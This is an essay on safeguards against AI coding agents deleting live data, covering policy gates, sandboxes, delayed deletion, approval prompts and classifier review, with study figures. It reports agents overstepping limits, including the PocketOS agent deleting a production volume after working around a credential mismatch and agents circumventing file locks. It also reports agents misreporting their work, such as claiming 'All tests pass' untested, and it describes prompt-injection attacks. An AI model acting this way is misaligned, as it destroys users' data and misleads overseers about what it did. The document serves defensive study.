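An instruction to the model can't be relied on to stop a harmful action, because the model may not follow it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt as a request rather than an enforcement mechanism. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that three models did not reliably keep to a list of permitted tools they had been given. Unauthorised calls fell to zero when a proxy, a program between the model and its tools, hid the forbidden tools and rejected calls to them. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*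 (2026), a precondition likewise gave a firm guarantee only after it was moved to the point where the tool runs.

A rule enforced outside the model can still be in the wrong place. Many coding tools filter the text of commands, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that an agent can delete a file with the command "rm", a line of Python or many other methods. A rule in the file system only has to recognise the deletion itself. In *Separation of Duties*, the full set of defences reduced the attack success rate from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, but with the policy rules alone, without the operating system's sandbox, the rate was 30.8 per cent.

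Rules based on folder names have a similar gap. A rule that let Claude Code delete anything inside the "mirror" would have allowed the script that followed 614 links into the live project. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) includes this kind of link in its tests, placed inside the permitted folder but leading outside it. If the live project had been read-only for the agent, the script would have failed there, whatever path it took.

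### Two policy systems and their results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives every task its own rules. A rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, such as "send a Slack message, but only to Alice", and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, while changes that widen them need approval. In the team's tests, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

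Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on the ASB benchmark. Every widening of the agent's permissions was approved automatically in these tests, so the results show how the system performs with a careless approver.

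*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates an organisation's written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. The rules take their facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes "the user has approved this", the software does not treat that as a fact, so a false belief about approval cannot get an action allowed. Each confirmation covers only one change, and an agent that retries after a failure has to ask again.

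With the gate, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent in a simulated airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in a simulated shop. The airline's starting figure drops to 36.8 per cent if one confirmation may cover several changes, but the improvement is large either way. The gated airline agent made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but the share of runs that succeeded without breaking the policy rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent. Most of the refused calls were changes the user had not confirmed.

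Yu and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same model.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

With only 16 ordinary tasks, the difference between the two systems in the last column could be due to chance. The comparison also favours NOMOS, because its developers wrote the banking policy and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary runs. But a standing rule in NOMOS plausibly explains its better result against attacks. A request such as "pay the bill, like last month" does not name an account, so rules derived from it cannot determine who may receive the money. The standing rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or already paid.

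An agent that follows a planted instruction resembles one that has made a mistake, because both faithfully carry out a wrong plan. But the attack results may overstate how well these systems protect against honest mistakes. An attacker usually wants something that has little to do with the user's task, such as a payment to a stranger, while a mistaken agent may misuse a permission that the task requires. The airline and shop results are better evidence about honest mistakes, since nobody was attacking those agents.

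### Delay and undo

A system can give people more time to notice an error by delaying permanent loss. The usual method is soft deletion, which hides the data but keeps it for a time. When the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request, Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

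The delay before permanent erasure should depend on how soon somebody would notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database at five o'clock on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday, before a weekday office reopens. The data should also disappear from view at once, because if the database keeps working until the final erasure, nobody will miss it while they can still recover it. The agent's credential must not let it permanently erase the deleted data.

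*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes, keeping them apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots as the agent works, so the agent can see what a command did and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the agent thought its changes were right, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as usual, and needed to consult the user less.

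Backups are the last resort and need to be out of the agent's reach. The agent's token at PocketOS had no effect on Railway's off-site copies, and Railway now also delays deleting ordinary backups.

Some actions cannot be undone, even with a good backup. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A deleted database can meet all three, but an email to a customer fails the last one because the customer will remember it even if the message is deleted.

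Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer edit a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the original snapshot removed both changes. A procedure that merged the versions kept the second writer's edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unmerged. PocketOS probably had a similar problem, because its customers had started rebuilding their bookings by the time Railway recovered the lost data.

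### Six safeguards and one deletion

In the orders example, four different errors could each lead to the same deletion of a production database. The table shows how six safeguards would work against each error if the server refuses all deletions by agents in production and the only credential available is one for the task.

| Safeguard | Slip: the plan names staging, the call names production | Lapse: the agent has lost "staging only" | Mode error: the agent takes production for a test system | Mistake: the agent decides to delete and rebuild production |
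|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument validation | No: "orders-prod" is a valid name | No: the name is valid | No: the name is valid | No: the name is valid |
| Repeating the target's name | Usually: the agent is likely to take the second name from its plan | No: the agent means to delete this database | No: the name fits the plan | No: the name fits the plan |
| Environment label read by the server | Yes: the label is "production" | Yes: the lost instruction is not needed | Yes: the label contradicts the agent's belief | Yes: the rule covers planned deletions too |
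| Confined credential | Yes: it works only in staging | Yes: it works only in staging | Yes: it works only in staging | Only if it excludes deletion, since the repair needs access to production |
| Active-use check | Yes: customers' orders use the database | Yes: the database is not unused | Yes: a test copy would not have this traffic | Probably, unless someone has taken the shop offline for the repair |
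| Delayed deletion | Recoverable if someone notices in time | Recoverable if someone notices in time | Recoverable if someone notices in time | Recoverable if someone notices in time |

Validation checks only the form of the call, and repeating the name compares the call with the plan, so neither can catch an error already in the plan. Repeating the name may also fail to catch a slip that comes from a strong habit.

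The environment label does well because the assumed rule is strict. A company that sometimes needs agents to delete things in production might instead require the agent to state which environment it expects, and refuse the call if the label differs. This would still stop the slip and the mode error, because in those cases the agent expects staging or a test system. It would not stop the lapse or the mistake, because the agent knows it is deleting things in production and would name the environment correctly.

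A confined credential can fail to stop a mode error. If the settings file that points to the live database also contains its password, the agent gets both the wrong database and the access needed to delete it. The credential therefore has to come from whoever assigned the task, not from the files the agent works with.

Delayed deletion is the only one of the six that works the same way against all four errors. But it does not prevent the outage, so customers cannot place orders until someone restores the database.

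### What rules miss and what they block

A precondition covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that they had deliberately left out of their preconditions, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The check allowed the unsafe action in every trial. In the simulated shop, 21 of the 40 violations that NOMOS missed fell under two policy clauses that its rules did not include. The 614 links were a similar danger, because a rule about deleting old copies probably wouldn't have mentioned them unless its writer had met the problem before.

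More rules, or stricter ones, block more legitimate work. Only 2 of the 42 refusals made by Reddy and colleagues' baggage allowance check were right. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, full enforcement reduced successful attacks from 18.5 per cent to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool. NOMOS lowered the completion of ordinary work by as much as 76 percentage points in parts of AgentDojo, where legitimate tasks and attacks both often required the agent to act on a name or address it had found in a document.

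Rules that a language model writes can block legitimate work. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate "authenticate the user before any action", the resulting rule also blocked the tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could begin. They found structural faults in 37 per cent of the draft rules for the airline and 13 per cent of those for the shop, which their software repaired or rejected. They also replayed a rule that looked sound over records of past work and found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Any company with such records could run the same test before it switches a rule on.

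A constraint that is too strict can leave a system with no protection. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, sandboxes have blocked test suites and project builds, and the tools then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off.

### When an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle

An agent that is sure of its plan may treat a refusal as another technical problem to solve. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that agents commonly tried to get around a file lock, and that an explicit rule stopped this in two of three models. The loss at PocketOS began similarly, when a credential did not match and the agent looked for another way to proceed.

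A blocked agent often just tries again. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents worked under strict security settings, and about a third of the trials hit at least one block. Trials that hit the network access block averaged 10.5 refusals. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and never found a permitted way to finish.

An agent that keeps trying a blocked action wastes time but does no damage if the block holds. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with a gate outside the model. Agents behind the gate tried to cross it in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped every attempt. All five steps involved the same combination of software and model.

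The wording of a refusal strongly affects whether an agent tries the blocked action again. Zheng and colleagues blocked changes that had become unsafe and varied what they told the agent. When they told it only that the version had changed, and showed it a possibly outdated copy of the record, it retried the unsafe change in 48.2 per cent of cases. When they told it that a precondition had failed and included the true state, it retried in 5.2 per cent. Naming the exact condition reduced this to 1.6 per cent. A good refusal therefore corrects the agent's false belief as well as stopping the action. However, these were small models, and a more capable one might use the same details to look for a way round the block.

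A precondition has to depend on facts that the agent cannot change with the access it has. If a database cannot be deleted while it has active connections, an agent could close them and send the deletion again. If the rule protects databases labelled "production", an agent that is allowed to edit labels could change the label to "staging". The agent need not intend any harm, because either step could look like routine preparation if it believes the deletion is right.

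### Permitted but unwise

Some harmful deletions break no rule. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete every database that nobody has used for a year, including those in production. One of them holds the only records of an old contract, which the company will need in a dispute six months later. The agent has permission to delete the database, and no application uses or depends on it.

Limits on authority do not help here, because the engineer granted the authority. Most preconditions do not help either, but two could. A label showing how long the company must keep the records would stop the deletion, if someone had thought to add it. Requiring a recent, restorable backup would allow the deletion but preserve a copy, even if nobody knew in advance why the records might matter.

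Delay and reversibility still work in principle, because they don't require anyone to define in advance which deletions are unwise. But a 48-hour window doesn't help if nobody notices the loss for six months. For data that people seldom look at, the company needs a separate backup that it keeps for years.

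## When does review by a person or another model catch a mistaken plan?

A colleague who remembered the old contract could have objected to deleting the unused database that held its only records, even though no rule protected the database. A reviewer, whether a person or a second model, looks at the plan afresh, as did the crew members who usually corrected wrong diagnoses in Woods's work on emergencies. But a fresh look helps little if the reviewer has only the agent's account.

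### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose the agent at PocketOS had asked for approval with the message "Deleting an unused staging volume to fix a credential error". The agent later said it had believed roughly that, and a reviewer who relied on the message would probably have agreed. To object, the reviewer would have needed Railway's own record of what the volume contained, the user's original request (which did not mention deletion), and a statement of what would stop working if the volume were deleted.

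Agents' reports leave out most of their actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions. The average report referred to about one action in eleven, partly because reports are short, typically making four claims for 59 actions. But when an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log, so a reader could easily miss the change. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only read and searched files.

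Step-by-step logs can mislead too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an agent ordering food logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval request should contain. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken a restriction set by the user. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the full invoices. The recipient and filename look fine. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different version of the request.

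| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

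The facts came from software that recorded the agent's calls, not from the agent. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the gain from the last step could be due to chance. Quoting the user's restriction should also help against lapses, because the reviewer sees an instruction the agent may have lost. But even the best-informed group approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and half of the requests these volunteers saw were harmful. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, which makes them easier to miss.

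### How often people notice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most requests are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these rates do not prove carelessness. To measure attention, researchers have to insert an action they know to be harmful.

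Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one in an approval prompt. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with people getting used to approving prompts, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

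People did better in a shorter test with plain-language descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Still, 12 of these participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have overlooked the problem, and others may have welcomed the extra help.

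Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up, so putting off the decision did not make them more careful.

People also notice mistakes more easily when the failure is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Destructive mistakes are often silent because the command runs without an error.

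A user may approve a dangerous action because the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports of damaged or exposed files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script looks routine whatever the script contains, so a request to run the script that followed 614 links into a live project would probably have looked routine too.

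### Approving commands or approving a plan

Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Users may read plans more closely, or they may find more to change in a plan. The figures don't show how many harmful plans users catch.

Reviewing an agent's plan should catch mistakes better than reviewing its individual actions, because the user can compare the plan with what they wanted. For example, a plan would show that the agent means to rebuild the production database, which the user couldn't tell from a single delete command. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some plan jointly with the agent to prevent errors rather than find them afterwards.

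*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a slip such as a wrong argument in a later command. A plan based on a false belief can also look sensible. "Delete the old mirror and rebuild it" seems reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know about the links. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident in answers whose errors they had missed.

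The plan can also change after approval. The PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a credential problem, so a plan approved earlier would not have mentioned the deletion. An agent that adds a destructive step therefore needs fresh approval for that step.

Users can check an agent's work at intermediate points instead of approving every command or checking only the result. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The researchers used a model of expected time to choose the intermediate points. With these checks, 48 participants finished tasks 13.54 per cent faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred them. The checks saved time by catching errors before later steps built on them.

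Those participants could redo the work, but a reviewer has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Otherwise, the request for approval is only a notification. If software holds changes back until the user accepts them, the user can instead review the finished work as one batch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this because people can then judge related actions together.

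### The classifier behind auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic distinguishes two ordinary reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. In the terms used here, this is usually a mistake about what it is authorized to do, or a violation if it knew the limit. An agent that makes an honest mistake has a false belief about what its action will affect, such as that a shared resource is a test one. The deletion at PocketOS appears to have involved both overeagerness and an honest mistake.

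The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier with two stages: a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs mainly because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic left both in.

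In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 routine tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

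Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for honest mistakes, which should be harder to catch for a classifier that sees no tool outputs. A command to delete a volume looks the same whether the volume serves staging or production. The classifier can still block the command because nobody asked for a deletion, but it cannot detect that the agent has confused the two environments. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by giving the classifier the current state of the repository before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

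Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version on ordinary but deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some belonged to other people. The classifier let through 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions it judged and blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because their test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The overall miss rate, which also counts file edits that the classifier never received, showed no clear trend as the requests became less specific.

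Evidence from real use favours the classifier over typical human approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Why a second model often agrees

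A second model helps only when it avoids the first model's mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that marked other models' answers also tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when they shared the error.

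Newer tests also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories and found an average correlation between their results of 0.43 or 0.21, depending on the scoring method. The paper describes the size of the correlation as unstable, but it was above zero with both methods.

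A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the agent and the reviewing model each fail to recognise a harmful deletion with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. *Who Audits Whom*, described below, uses the standard result:

chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the reviewing model each miss 10% of harmful deletions. Out of 1,000 such deletions, both models miss 10 if their failures are independent, 29 if the correlation is 0.21, and 49 if it is 0.43. If the correlation is 1, they both miss 100, as many as the agent would have missed alone. The correlations of 0.21 and 0.43 come from question answering, so the figures for deletions may differ.

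Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not ensure that a mistaken plan is caught. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of AI auditors, calculates that when the correlation between reviewers is 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent opinions.

Mixing models still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining different models produced less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent.

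Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside statement of what the software should do, a reviewing model from another company can compare code only with code and not with the user's intention. The same problem occurs without language models. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that used the same table of constants and therefore agreed on the same errors. Someone found the errors by going back to the source's own definitions. For a deletion, the equivalent is to have the reviewing model query the hosting company's records instead of reading the agent's transcript.

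### Which actions are worth an interruption

The argument for frequent human approval is that it draws on knowledge no model or rule has access to, such as a coming dispute over an old contract. But frequent requests can exhaust users' attention, and users may then remove the safeguard altogether. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so a long run of approvals may not be a good reason for software to relax its checks.

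Asking users to approve fewer actions need not reduce supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. In Yan's study, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user. This blocked 53.9 per cent of unrequested actions, close to the 59.6 per cent blocked when users reviewed every action. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions, so participants had approved every one that went ahead.

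A tired approver catches few of the dangerous commands that a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier would have allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those.

Both sides of the argument fit into one comparison. An approval request is worth making when

chance of harm × share of harm the reviewer catches × cost of the loss > cost of the review.

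Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and a check takes 33 seconds. If a harmful deletion destroys 100 hours of work, each check saves three minutes on average and is worth making. If the user can restore the file in five minutes, each check saves only 0.15 seconds on average and wastes the reviewer's time. Unnecessary checks may also make the reviewer less likely to catch a harmful deletion later.

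By this test, human review is justified before an agent permanently deletes data that has no separate copy, makes a payment, messages outsiders, or changes credentials or permissions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists nearly the same actions and suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps. Review is also justified for changes to production systems, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes ones themselves even when auto mode is on. A deletion that the owner can reverse for a week usually doesn't need human review, provided someone would notice the loss within that week.

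The choice of reviewer also matters. The engineer who asked the agent to delete the unused databases would probably approve its list, because it is what they asked for. The contract records would be more likely to survive if the approval request went to each database's owner, with a note of what the database contains and whether another copy exists.
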